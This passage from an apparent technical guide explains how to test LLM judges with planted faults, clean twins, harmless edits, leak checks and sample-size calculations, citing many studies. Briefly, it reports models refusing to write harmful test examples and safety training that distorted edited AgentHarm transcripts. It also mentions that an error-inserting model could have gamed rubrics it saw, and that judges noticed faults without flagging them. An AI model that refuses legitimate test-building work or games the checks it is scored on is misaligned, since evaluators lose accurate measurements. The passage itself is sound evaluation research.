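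Asking a model for a flawed version is faster when the team wants many cases, or faults that involve more than a phrase. *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM tool that generates answers that meet a criterion, answers that fail it, and borderline answers, all for the same question. Other generators control how severe the damage is, as in *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026), where a model degrades reference texts to preset levels.

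Santillán Cooper and colleagues interviewed five AI practitioners, who raised concerns about generated test data. One concern was circularity, because the model that writes the test may have the same blind spots as the model that takes it. Another practitioner called such data a "copy of a copy" that can amplify bias at each step. Using different models to write and judge the cases reduces the circularity, though models trained on similar data may still miss the same things. Some models also refuse to write harmful examples, and others return output that the software can't read.

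To build failing cases for the shop's fourth fear, the team needs to degrade the system itself. It could withhold the refund policy, swap in a weaker model or undo an earlier fix, then collect fresh answers. It would be risky to assume that every answer from the damaged system is faulty. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested this kind of setup by altering the passages that three models used to answer questions. One alteration changed the reported rise in attendance at WNBA basketball games in Caitlin Clark's first season from 48% to 35%. An editing model had to rewrite every supplied passage that stated or implied the original claim, so that the evidence stayed consistent. Of 300 alterations, 275 passed all five of the study's validity checks.

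Even so, only 437 of the 897 answers gave the false value alone, and another 53 gave both values. The rest included refusals, answers that pointed out a conflict and answers that avoided the altered claim. Labelling all 897 "faulty" would have been wrong for many of them, but labelling those "sound" would also have been wrong. Judges flagged some answers that had avoided the planted claim, and people who reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms found no real ones, because the answers contained other errors, had the wrong label or were unclear. Someone therefore has to read the damaged system's answers before the team uses them to score a judge.

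Degrading a system can also make the test too easy. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) removed key safety constraints from a system that handles support tickets, and the share of outputs that passed its policy check fell by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on the other. The release gate blocked the system on both sets, as almost any working gate would. It also blocked a second variant, which changed how the system routed tickets and lowered the policy pass rate by only 8 and 2 points. But with 60 tickets per set, two points is about one ticket, so this result would be more informative alongside the gate's results on an unchanged system.

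For the fifth fear, the team can run the assistant in a simulated shop and make the order system return the wrong delivery date. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) does this for 24 tasks in areas such as travel booking and file management. Because the experimenters control the code behind the tools, they can place a fault only at the step they choose. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a wider range of faults, including delays, errors, corrupted data and calls redirected to the wrong tool. Redirecting a call has no effect unless the wrong tool behaves differently from the intended one. The fault injector logs each fault in a separate record, which supplies part of the label.

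The log shows that something went wrong around the agent, but the agent may have noticed and recovered. *Aegis* (2025) and *AgenTracer* (2025) deal with this by starting from runs that succeeded, planting an error and keeping only the runs that then fail. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can still have the same fault and the same bad outcome even though a later tool call showed the agent the correct data in only one of them. Ignoring the right delivery date, for example, is a different failure from never having seen it, so a stored case should include everything the agent saw.

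### Checking the label

Before storing a constructed failure, the team should check that the fault is present and that it matters. It should also check that the text is still plausible and that nothing else changed, because otherwise the judge may react to other flaws introduced by the edit instead of the fault.

An unintended difference between correct and false answers can affect a whole benchmark. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this in MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each have one correct answer and one false answer written by a model. Of 1,000 correct answers, 510 referred to a source text that a judge would not see, while more than 85% of the false answers could be understood without one. The false answers also tended not to support their claims with evidence. A judge could have favoured the correct answers for their citations without knowing any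 medicine. Farrow and colleagues dropped the 510 pairs in which the correct answer referred to an unseen text.

For their main experiment they built new pairs and checked each one. They defined 13 types of medical error from published studies, then revised the list with clinicians. It includes wrong doses, wrong numerical thresholds, missed contraindications, invented evidence and under-triage, which means advising a patient to wait when the condition needs attention. The procedure was as follows:

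1. OpenAI's o3 answers a question from a medical benchmark.
2. Two models separately decide which error types could apply to the answer. A dosage error, for example, needs an answer that mentions medication. A type goes forward only if both models agree.
3. Another model inserts one error of that type and declares what it changed.
4. A program checks that the declared changes reproduce the new answer and that the edit is small enough. A dosage error may remove at most six tokens (words or parts of words) and add six, while a treatment error may replace up to 90.
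5. A model checks that the error is present, that it could affect diagnosis or treatment and that the answer still reads fluently.
6. If an edit fails a check, the inserting model gets the feedback and one more attempt. A second failure means that the pair is discarded.

Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, then examined 117 of the edited answers, with two reviewers for each. They judged whether the edit could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and answered yes in 80.3% of reviews. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the answers, just above the 68% expected if each had said yes to a random 80%.

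Much of the disagreement was over invented evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and unnecessary urgency. One edit attached an invented study to a correct statistic about hair transplants. Neither the physiotherapist nor the doctor who reviewed it disputed that the study was invented, but the physiotherapist thought it would not change the patient's care, while the doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent. It is often easy to check that a fault is present, but whether it matters can depend on who reviews it, so the team should decide which faults matter before it scores the judge.

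### How rubrics handled the planted errors

The judges in this study were rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, and a grader model applies the criteria one at a time. Farrow and colleagues scored each original answer and its edited version with the benchmark's own rubric. The two versions received the same score in 57.7% of pairs on HealthBench, 76.6% on LiveMedBench and 89.2% on HealthBench Professional. The table compares the clinicians' view of six error types with the HealthBench scores.

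| Error type | Reviews saying it could change care | Original scored higher | Edited answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 72.8% | 3.7% |
| Treatment error | 94.4% | 60.5% | 5.6% |
| Missed contraindication | 94.4% | 56.7% | 4.6% |
| Dosage error | 100% | 19.9% | 11.6% |
| Threshold error | 100% | 15.8% | 12.3% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 18.8% | 15.6% |

The clinicians' percentages come from only 18 reviews per error type, but in all 18 reviews of dosage errors they judged the error serious, and the rubrics mostly missed these errors. This is probably because rubric writers can anticipate that an answer should send a patient to hospital, but they can't list every dose that a model might get wrong. The shop's list of fears has the same limitation. Adding explicit criteria for the planted error types raised detection of invented evidence to 90.6% on a subset of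 HealthBench, but the criterion for invented evidence also led the grader to flag genuine studies as invented.

The model that inserted the errors worked without the rubrics. With them, it could have contradicted a criterion every time, and the rubrics would have looked much better. The shop's team should likewise plant its faults without consulting the judge's prompt.

Farrow and colleagues also tested answers from other models, and their results show that using a weaker model to test a judge can be misleading. Under HealthBench's rubrics, o3's answers averaged 0.607 and those of OpenBioLLM-70B, an older medical model, averaged 0.185. A team that tested the rubrics by swapping in the weaker model might conclude from the large drop in score that the rubrics work, even though they would still miss most single dosage errors.

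The result does not seem to depend on one grader or one way of inserting errors. Ties were also the most common outcome on HealthBench with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 as graders, and results were similar across the three models used to insert errors. However, nobody had verified that o3's original answers were free of errors. This matters less for comparing two versions of an answer than it would for labelling the original "sound".

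### Human review of generated cases

Farrow and colleagues' pipeline tightly limits each edit. A team that lets a model rewrite whole answers, or the record of an agent's work, has to rely more on review. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from RAND for generating such cases. In its "label flip" test, a model rewrites an answer so that it clearly violates the rubric, or so that the correct verdict reverses, while keeping the topic and structure. A second model checks that the new version has the intended label, and a person can then accept, edit or reject it. The tool also makes changes to layout and wording that should not change the verdict.

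For agent transcripts, one model reads the transcript and plans a series of edits, a second makes them one message at a time, and a third keeps a running summary so that later edits fit the earlier ones. The edits can push a transcript towards violating the rubric or towards satisfying it.

Dev and colleagues tried the tool on four benchmarks. For the three that involve single texts, reviewers found the generated cases acceptable without edits. For the fourth, AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, reviewers changed at least one message in 14 of the 16 transcripts meant to violate the rubric, but in only two of the 16 meant to satisfy it. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety training of GPT-4o, which did the editing. Without the human review, some transcripts would probably have been labelled violations without containing a proper one, and the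 tool would have penalised judges for passing them.

They tested four judge models, all of them at least several generations old by now. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse that threatens public safety, the judges gave the expected verdict on 30% to 70% of the label flips. On HarmBench, which covers harmful content more broadly, they did so on 53% to 80%. The AgentHarm results were better:

| Judge | Violating transcripts judged correctly | Satisfying transcripts judged correctly |
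|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Claude Opus 4.5 missed more violations than the others, but 16 cases are too few to rank them. The 95% confidence interval is 44% to 86% for 11 of 16, and 64% to 97% for 14 of 16. In the fourth benchmark, PERSUADE, judges score student essays from 1 to 6. When the tool generated essays for each score level, the judges matched the intended score 58% to 77% of the time, though their average error was less than half a point.

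A low score on generated cases can mean that the judge missed the faults or that some of the labels are wrong. The team can find out which by reading the disputed cases, and should start with any answer labeled faulty that several different judges pass.

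## Clean twins and cases the judge must pass

A judge that flags every output catches every constructed failure, but its perfect catch rate is worthless. The team can detect this only by also running the judge on outputs it should pass. The most useful of these is the clean twin, the unaltered answer used to make the constructed failure.

### Paired discrimination

Suppose the shop's team turns 40 good answers into 40 constructed failures and runs three judges on all 80 texts:

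| Judge | Constructed failures flagged | Clean twins flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 0 |
| B | 34 of 40 (85%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | +0.20 |
| C | 28 of 40 (70%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | +0.65 |

Paired discrimination is the share of constructed failures that the judge flags minus the share of their clean twins that it flags. A is the best judge and C the worst when ranked by catch rate, but ranking by paired discrimination reverses the order.

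Counting pairs gives the same figure. If judge B flags both versions in 25 pairs, only the faulty version in 9, only the clean twin in 1, and neither in 5, its paired discrimination is (9 − 1)/40, or 0.20. The 25 pairs in which it flags both versions count as catches in its 85%, but the planted fault made no difference to the verdict in those pairs.

The team should report both flag rates as well as their difference. A judge that flags all the failures and 40% of the twins has a paired discrimination of 0.60, and so does one that flags 60% of the failures and none of the twins. In a product with few faults, the first would give the team a very large number of false alarms. The team should also reread any twin that the judge flags, because the original answer may contain a fault that nobody noticed.

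Xu's *J*, the measure used for the thirteen checks in a live system, is calculated by a similar subtraction, but it compares broken builds with unrelated acceptable ones. A constructed failure and its twin answer the same question for the same customer, so a difference between the judge's verdicts on them is much easier to attribute to the fault.

### A simulated support desk

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how far a catch rate can mislead. In its simulated support desk, an agent handles refund requests with seven tools for tasks such as looking up an order, checking eligibility and paying a refund. A fixed script that follows the desk's procedure produced 100 correct runs. A program then made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six fault types, by changing one step of a correct run and replaying it. The payment tool pays even if the agent skipped the eligibility check, so a run can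 break the procedure and still give the customer the right refund.

Two of the judges used the same model, Qwen 2.5 14B. One read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, while the other read every step and was instructed to check each one against the procedure. The table gives the share of faults that each judge flagged, with the judge's paired discrimination in brackets.

| Fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
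|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented item number | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Pays a refund without checking eligibility | No | 74% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds the full price although a fee applies | No | 76% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
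| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

The first four faults leave the reply the same as in the correct run, so the reply-only judge received identical text for the faulty run and its twin and could not tell them apart. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, which a test without twins would have counted as detections.

The rates differ because the judge flagged some kinds of request more often than others. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds and 10 of 17 correct refunds with a restocking fee, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the agent escalated the case because the return period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The third and fourth faults can occur only where a refund is due, so they appeared only in runs that the judge tended to flag even without a fault.

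This is also why each fault needs its own twin. The reply-only judge flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs overall. Subtracting that 33% from its 76% on the fourth fault would give a discrimination of +0.43, when the true figure is zero.

Sorting the faults by their consequences does not solve the problem either. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation and 45% of the others, which makes it look better at catching serious faults. But paired discrimination was only +0.39 for the first group and +0.05 for the second, and all of it came from the two fault types that change the reply.

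The step-checking judge did much better, flagging all 200 faults of the first four types and none of the 100 correct runs, but it missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. The program had chosen each promise from four fixed sentences. The judge caught all eight cases of one sentence, about a voucher, but only one of the 42 cases that used the other three. In one run the reply said that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no step mentioned one. The judge went through all six steps and approved the run with a confidence of 0.92.

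Mohammadi also gave the step-checking instructions to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one. Its 99% catch rate was the highest in the study, but its paired discrimination was −0.01.

In a follow-up, Mohammadi separated what the judge reads from what it is told to assess. On the first four fault types, a judge that read every step but was told to assess only the reply reached +0.69, compared with +1.00 for one told to check each step. A judge told to check the steps but given no access to them stayed at about zero.

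Mohammadi ran the follow-up with the same model weights on a newer version of the serving software. The reply-only judge flagged 20% to 26% of the first four fault types, down from 34% to 76%, and its paired discrimination was again zero. A team that tracked only the catch rate would have concluded that the judge had become worse at detecting faults, when it had never been able to tell faulty runs from clean ones. The step-checking judge changed its verdict on eight of the 400 runs.

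The rates come from two small, old models on one simulated desk, so they probably won't carry over to other judges. The zeros for unchanged replies, however, apply to any judge whose verdict depends only on the request and the reply. The results don't measure how often such faults occur in practice, because Mohammadi chose the mix of faults.

### What 100 clean runs cannot certify

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate reaches 3.6%. (The 3/*n* rule gives 3% because it is a one-sided bound.) A rate of 3.6% would matter more the rarer faults are.

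Suppose 5% of an agent's runs are faulty. The judge catches 86% of faulty runs overall, so in 1,000 runs it would flag about 43 of the 50 faulty ones. If its false-alarm rate is zero, every flag is correct. If the rate is 3.6%, it also flags about 34 of the 950 sound runs, and only about 55% of its flags are correct. A test on 100 clean runs is too small to distinguish between these two rates, so it doesn't justify letting the judge block releases by itself.

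### Edits that should not change the verdict

A judge can also do well on clean twins for the wrong reason. If every planted fault leaves the answer a little clumsy, a judge that flags clumsy writing will separate the two versions perfectly. The shop's team can test for this with a meaning-preserving edit, which changes the wording of a good answer without making it better or worse:

> You have 30 days to send back your headphones, which arrived on 3 May. If they are unused and you return them by 2 June, we will refund your card within five working days of getting them. You pay for return postage.

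The judge should pass this version, just as it passed the original. The team can also reword the constructed failure, and the judge should still flag it.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both whether judges catch meaningful edits and whether they pass harmless ones. The judges assessed whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more certain, such as by deleting "may", or changed only the presentation.

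Different families of models wrote, checked and judged the edits. Three people labelled all 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence was the edit. Chen and colleagues dropped any type of edit on which these annotators agreed less than 75% of the time, and any individual edit whose majority label did not match its purpose. This left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that should not.

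Each of seven judges gave scores, which Chen and colleagues converted into verdicts. They set the cut-off for each judge so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the meaning-preserving edits. The table shows how often the verdict changed, averaged over the judges:

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "most" | Yes | 44.5% |
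| Extend the claim to another domain | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Present one observation as a general property | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Change the register | No | 5.3% |
| Change the format | No | 2.9% |

Across the seven judges, the verdict stayed the same on 94.5% of the edits that should not affect it, but changed on only 31.9% of those that should. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56.1% of the real changes, and the weakest, Llama 4 Scout, caught 9.3%. Most of the judges are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. With a looser cut-off, the judges would also have caught more of the real changes, but they would have reacted to more harmless edits.

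Stability and sensitivity have to stay separate figures, because a judge can average 50% across the two and still be useless. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 100% for stability and 0% for sensitivity, and one that changes its verdict after any edit scores the reverse.

Harmless edits were hard to write. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad sentences, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a new claim. For 67.4% of the first 46 edits meant to change only the length, most annotators thought the claim had changed. Three revisions of the prompt did not fix this. A program that rejected a fixed list of such phrases reduced the share to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether adding a short explanation changes a claim. Chen and colleagues therefore excluded both types of lengthening edit from the results.

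### MAWILE

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Megagon Labs that generates edits for testing a team's own judge. It offers 16 edits that should leave the verdict unchanged and seven that should lower it. Some of the harmless edits change the judge's own prompt or rubric, for example by reordering the criteria. A separate model checks the edits before they reach the judge.

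The tool also reruns the judge several times on unmodified items, because some verdicts change by chance. Hassell and colleagues tried the tool with three judges and two models that wrote the edits, and the ranges below cover those two models. On MT-Bench, the judge scores conversations from 1 to 10. On GSM8K, it decides whether a solution to a maths problem is correct.

| Task and judge | Accuracy | Changed on a plain rerun | Changed after a harmless edit | Degradations detected |
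|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54–56% | 2.3–3.2% | 5.7–6.0% | 63–65% |
| MT-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 4.0–5.3% | 11.7–12.2% | 65–69% |
| MT-Bench, Gemma 3 4B | 50–51% | 0.1–0.5% | 2.4–2.8% | 47–53% |
| GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96–97% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 41–55% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 0.3% | 0.3–0.6% | 49–68% |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 4B | 90–91% | 0.4–0.7% | 3.6–3.9% | 9–10% |

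On MT-Bench, Gemma gave the most stable verdicts and detected the fewest degradations. On GSM8K, even the judge with 98% accuracy missed between a third and a half of the degradations. That range depends partly on which model wrote the edits. DeepSeek detected 49% of those written by Qwen 3.8 Max and 68% of those written by Kimi K3, so detection rates from different sets of constructed failures are hard to compare.

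Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the rubric. In one MT-Bench audit, the tool's planning model left out edits that lengthen or shorten an answer because the rubric rewards depth. It included reordering the rubric, which changed 15.9% of DeepSeek's scores by more than the permitted one point, compared with 4.0% on plain reruns. One conversation's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0.

Hassell and colleagues warn that the tool measures sensitivity to change, not correctness. If the shop's judge had an old policy with a 60-day return period, it could give stable verdicts on reworded answers and react properly when somebody deleted a condition, but it would still approve answers that promised 60 days. To find this fault, the team needs answers whose correct verdicts it has established independently.

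### Same answer, different question

Another kind of control keeps the answer the same and changes the question. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an outdated document. It used 48 cases in which one RFC, a technical document about the internet, replaced another. Each question asks which document specified a topic on a given date. The judge reads the answer along with the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents.

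| Case | What the answer cites | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old document, on a date after its replacement | Faulty |
| Control | The new document, on the same date | Sound |
| Date control | The old document, on a date before its replacement | Sound |
| Decoy | A different old document, which a newer one updated but did not replace | Sound |

In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, about as many as far stronger models did. But it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls, so it was flagging old documents regardless of the date. Adding two worked examples to its prompt reduced these false alarms to five.

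The judges in the main experiment handled dates much better. GPT-5.5 caught 46 faults and flagged eight decoys but no date controls. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43 and flagged six decoys. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 37, and flagged three date controls and nine decoys.

The shop's team can apply the idea by pairing the same answer, which promises 90 days, with a policy that allows 90 days. The judge should now pass the answer. A judge that treats "90 days" as an error because its prompt once gave that example would wrongly flag it.

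Controls also help the team assess changes to the judge's inputs. Shah and colleagues gave the judges a record of which documents were still in force, with half of the replacements deleted. GPT-5.5 caught nine of the 24 affected faults, down from 23, and passed the other 15 answers without objection. A warning that the record was incomplete brought its catches back to 23, but the number of decoys it flagged rose from none to eight of 48, which a test using only the faults would have missed.

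### Catching the fault for the right reason

Shah and colleagues count a catch only if the judge names the cited document and gives "replaced" as the reason. The shop's guards store a reason with each expected verdict for the same purpose.

This rule matters most when the judge lacks the evidence it needs. In the pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to all 24 faulty answers when it saw only the citation, but gave the right reason for just 11. Once it had both documents, the rule did not change its score on the faults.

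The rule also affects the count of false alarms. Given both documents, Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 correct answers that cited the new document, but never for citing an out-of-date document. Shah and colleagues suspect that the wording of the questions provoked many of these objections. If any objection blocks a release, all 22 are false alarms in practice, so a team should count both objections for the reason under test and objections of any kind.

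A judge that gives the correct reason for flagging a faulty run still needs to be tested on the clean twin. In Mohammadi's study, Llama 3.1 8B named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, but it also flagged every correct run. Mohammadi also points out that the model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

### How controls give themselves away

Controls are useful only if the judge has to read the content to tell them from the faults. Several other clues can reveal the label:

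| Clue | Example in the shop's test set | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The judge's input includes the file name "refund-bad-07" | Use random identifiers and keep the labels in a separate file |
| Order | Faulty and clean answers alternate, or twins appear side by side | Shuffle the answers and judge each one in a separate call |
| Style | A model wrote the faulty answers and staff wrote the sound ones | Have the same model reword both, or use every style in both groups |
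| Length | Every faulty answer is missing a sentence | Include faults that make answers longer, and sound answers that are short |
| Type of statement | Only the faulty answers contain a promise | Include sound answers with promises that the policy supports |

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, ran into three of these problems while testing a model that checks whether bug reports from AI code reviewers are true. In the first control set, the identifiers showed which reports were false, and false and genuine reports alternated. Kwon replaced this set with one that had neutral identifiers and the reports in random order. The checker then rejected all 12 false reports and accepted 11 of the 12 genuine ones, abstaining on the last.

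However, six of the 12 false reports stated that the code was correct. The checker could have rejected these without reading the code, because a genuine bug report would not say that. Only the other six really test the checker. It caught all six, but with so few cases its miss rate could still be as high as 39%. Kwon also wrote the false reports, so someone else's might be harder to detect.

A clue does not always affect the result. In an earlier test, Kwon had mixed in invented reports with identifiers such as "SEED-A", which could have revealed that they were planted. Kwon repeated the test with neutral identifiers and a new order. Both times, the checker rejected all 12 invented reports and accepted all 35 genuine ones, so it had not relied on the identifiers. Any team that discovers a leak after a test can run this check with little effort.

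Length and style are harder to control. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that use only surface features, such as length and punctuation, on four public benchmarks in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The predictors chose the answer labelled better in 55% to 67% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. RewardBench's designers limited the length of the better answers to try to prevent a bias towards long ones. As a result, picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. Surface features predicted the label least well on RM-Bench, which presents each pair in three different styles so that style is a poor guide to the label.

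Shah and colleagues found a subtler leak after their main runs. They had matched the decoys to the real replacements on features such as date and title, but not on how similar each abstract was to the old one. Where the titles matched, a replacement usually repeated much of the old abstract, with a median similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.17 for decoys. Judges could therefore have told many replacements from decoys by this similarity alone. Matching on it as well would have made the decoys a stronger test.

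The shop's team can look for leaks by trying to predict the labels from length, punctuation and formatting. If this works much better than chance, the test set needs repair. The prediction should use the same inputs as the judge, because some clues appear only when two answers are compared. If each faulty answer is slightly shorter than its twin, a judge that sees both can flag the shorter one. A judge that sees one answer at a time gains much less from the length difference, because an answer may be short only because the question was simple.

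## How small a decline can be detected

The shop's first guard plants a large error by changing a 30-day return period to 90 days. A judge that catches it may still miss an answer that says 31 days, so the team needs to measure how small a fault the judge can catch in a single answer. It also needs to measure how small a rise in the share of faulty answers would show in the judge's flag rate. These need separate tests, because a judge can catch most faults and still raise so many false alarms that the team overlooks a tripling of the fault rate.

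### Faults of graded severity

To find the smallest fault the judge catches, the team makes several versions of the same fault, from gross to slight, and compares the catch rates. Suppose it takes 40 correct answers that state the 30-day period and writes four faulty versions of each:

| Return period stated | Answers flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 40 of 40 | 91–100% |
| 90 days | 38 of 40 | 83–99% |
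| 45 days | 31 of 40 | 62–88% |
| 31 days | 7 of 40 | 9–32% |
| 30 days (clean twin) | 2 of 40 | 1–17% |

As the error gets smaller, the catch rate falls from 100% almost to the false-alarm rate. The team has to decide what counts as reliable. If it requires the whole interval for the catch rate to lie above 80%, the judge is reliable at 90 days but not at 45.

The curve applies only to this type of fault. A small edit can still do real harm, for example when a customer posts the headphones back on day 31 and loses the whole refund because of a one-day error.

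Comparing severity across different types of fault is harder. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors of eight types in the records of agents that had completed tasks in a simulated hospital system. Fixed rules, which no clinician had reviewed, assigned each error to one of four tiers of potential harm. Averaged over six judges, paired discrimination was 0.16 higher for the top tier than for the rest. But the top tier had only 12 errors, and nine of them were wrong doses, which the judges caught well in any tier, so the judges may have been responding to the type of error rather than its severity. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with their edits to scientific claims, because the type of edit largely determined its length. Varying the severity within one type, as in the table above, avoids this problem.

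A judge may also detect a fault without flagging it. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had called a run safe, and in nine of them the judge acknowledged that a value the agent reported contradicted the patient's record. For such a judge, clearer instructions on what to flag may help more than a stronger model.

Judges and people can also disagree about which faults are worse. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people and models rated the same texts containing errors. People scored texts with a colour error 20 points lower than those with an age error, while GPT-4o scored them about the same. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result is a reason for somebody who knows the product to rank the faults before the team looks at the judge's scores.

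### REFINE

If the judge gives scores instead of a pass or fail, the team can also check whether it ranks the versions correctly. An early example is *DHP Benchmark* (2024), which damaged texts to a minor or major degree and checked whether models lowered their scores. *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) describes REFINE, a more elaborate system that IBM used to choose judges for work on COBOL.

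REFINE produces three outputs of decreasing quality for each input. The method depends on the task:

- **Translating COBOL into Java:** three Llama 3 models, with 70, 3 and 1 billion parameters, each translate the same program.
- **Summarising COBOL:** a tool called DeQrease copies the first part of a good summary and then makes a model favour less likely words. Copying less of the original makes the result worse.
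- **Writing COBOL from instructions:** a model adds two errors to a correct program, such as a misspelt command or a reversed comparison. It then changes half of the names in the result to make the third version.

A filter then checks the intended order. One model call scores the output given the input, and another scores how well the input matches what could be reconstructed from the output. REFINE averages the two scores and keeps a set of three only if the averages never rise as the intended quality falls. This left 174 of 241 sets for translation, 234 of 300 for writing COBOL, and 147 of 285 for summaries.

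The judge under test then scores each output from 1 to 7. Its alignment score is the share of pairs in which the better output gets the higher score, averaged over all inputs. Three outputs make three pairs, so a judge that scores them 6, 6 and 3 gets two of the three pairs right. Ties count as errors because otherwise a judge that gave every output the same score would get a perfect alignment score.

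Fandina and colleagues tested six models with two prompts each, making 12 judges per task. Llama 3.2 3B did badly on all three tasks. DeepSeek Coder, which specialises in code, did unexpectedly badly on summaries and translations. Most of the others performed too similarly to tell apart.

For summaries, Fandina and colleagues therefore built a second set with smaller differences. On the filter's 100-point scale, the average gaps between neighbouring quality levels shrank from 11.8 and 18.4 points to 7.3 and 13.0. The three best judges scored lower on this set, and two improved after Fandina and colleagues rewrote their prompts. In IBM's wider use of REFINE, alignment scores rose from below 0.7 to above 0.9 on some coding tasks, although IBM doesn't disclose which judges it finally chose.

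These scores are probably too high for some of the judges. The filter used Llama 3 405B for all three tasks and Mistral Medium for two. It removed sets that these models ranked in the wrong order, which gave them an advantage when they were later tested as judges. Two of the three best judges of summaries used these models. Fandina and colleagues also rewrote the prompts after studying failures in the ranking test and reported the improvement on the same finer set, so the gain might be smaller on new summaries.

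A correct ranking also gives little information about the size of the differences. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) corrupted images at three levels and measured the rank correlation between the level and the average drop in the judge's score. This correlation reaches its maximum of 1 whenever each level lowers the score more than the last, even if the drops are tiny. With three levels, a random order would give a perfect correlation one time in six.

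In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater mostly agreed that one version of a program was more readable than another, but the judge reported a gap 2.8 times as large as the rater's. One rater and 20 pairs are too few to show which of them was wrong. A team that wants to block releases when the average score falls by half a point needs to know how large a fault causes that drop, and it can't learn this from a ranking.

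### How a rise in faults reaches the flag rate

A judge's false alarms and misses make a rise in faults look smaller than it is. With prevalence π, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *a*, the flag rate is *f* = *a* + π(*s* − *a*), as derived earlier. If an update raises the prevalence from π₁ to π₂ and leaves the judge's error rates unchanged, subtracting the two flag rates gives

*f*₂ − *f*₁ = (π₂ − π₁)(*s* − *a*) = (π₂ − π₁)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

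If the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the multiplier is 0.75. An update that triples the share of faulty answers from 2% to 6% then raises the flag rate from 6.5% to 9.5%. The four-point rise in faulty answers appears as a three-point rise in flags, many of which are false alarms.

The number of outputs needed from each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)] / (*f*₂ − *f*₁)²

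Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power. For the shop's judge, this comes to 7.85 × (0.0608 + 0.0860) / 0.0009, or about 1,280 outputs per version. The same calculation for other judges shows which errors cost the most:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag rate before | Flag rate after | Outputs per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 370 |
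| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.6% | 4.8% | 470 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 6.9% | 10.7% | 870 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 6.5% | 9.5% | 1,280 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 5.5% | 6.5% | 8,850 |

Eliminating the judge's 5% false-alarm rate would reduce the number of outputs the team needs to test more than eliminating its 20% miss rate would, because almost all answers are sound. If experts can label answers almost perfectly, the team can detect the same decline with about 370 expert labels per version as with 1,280 verdicts from the judge.

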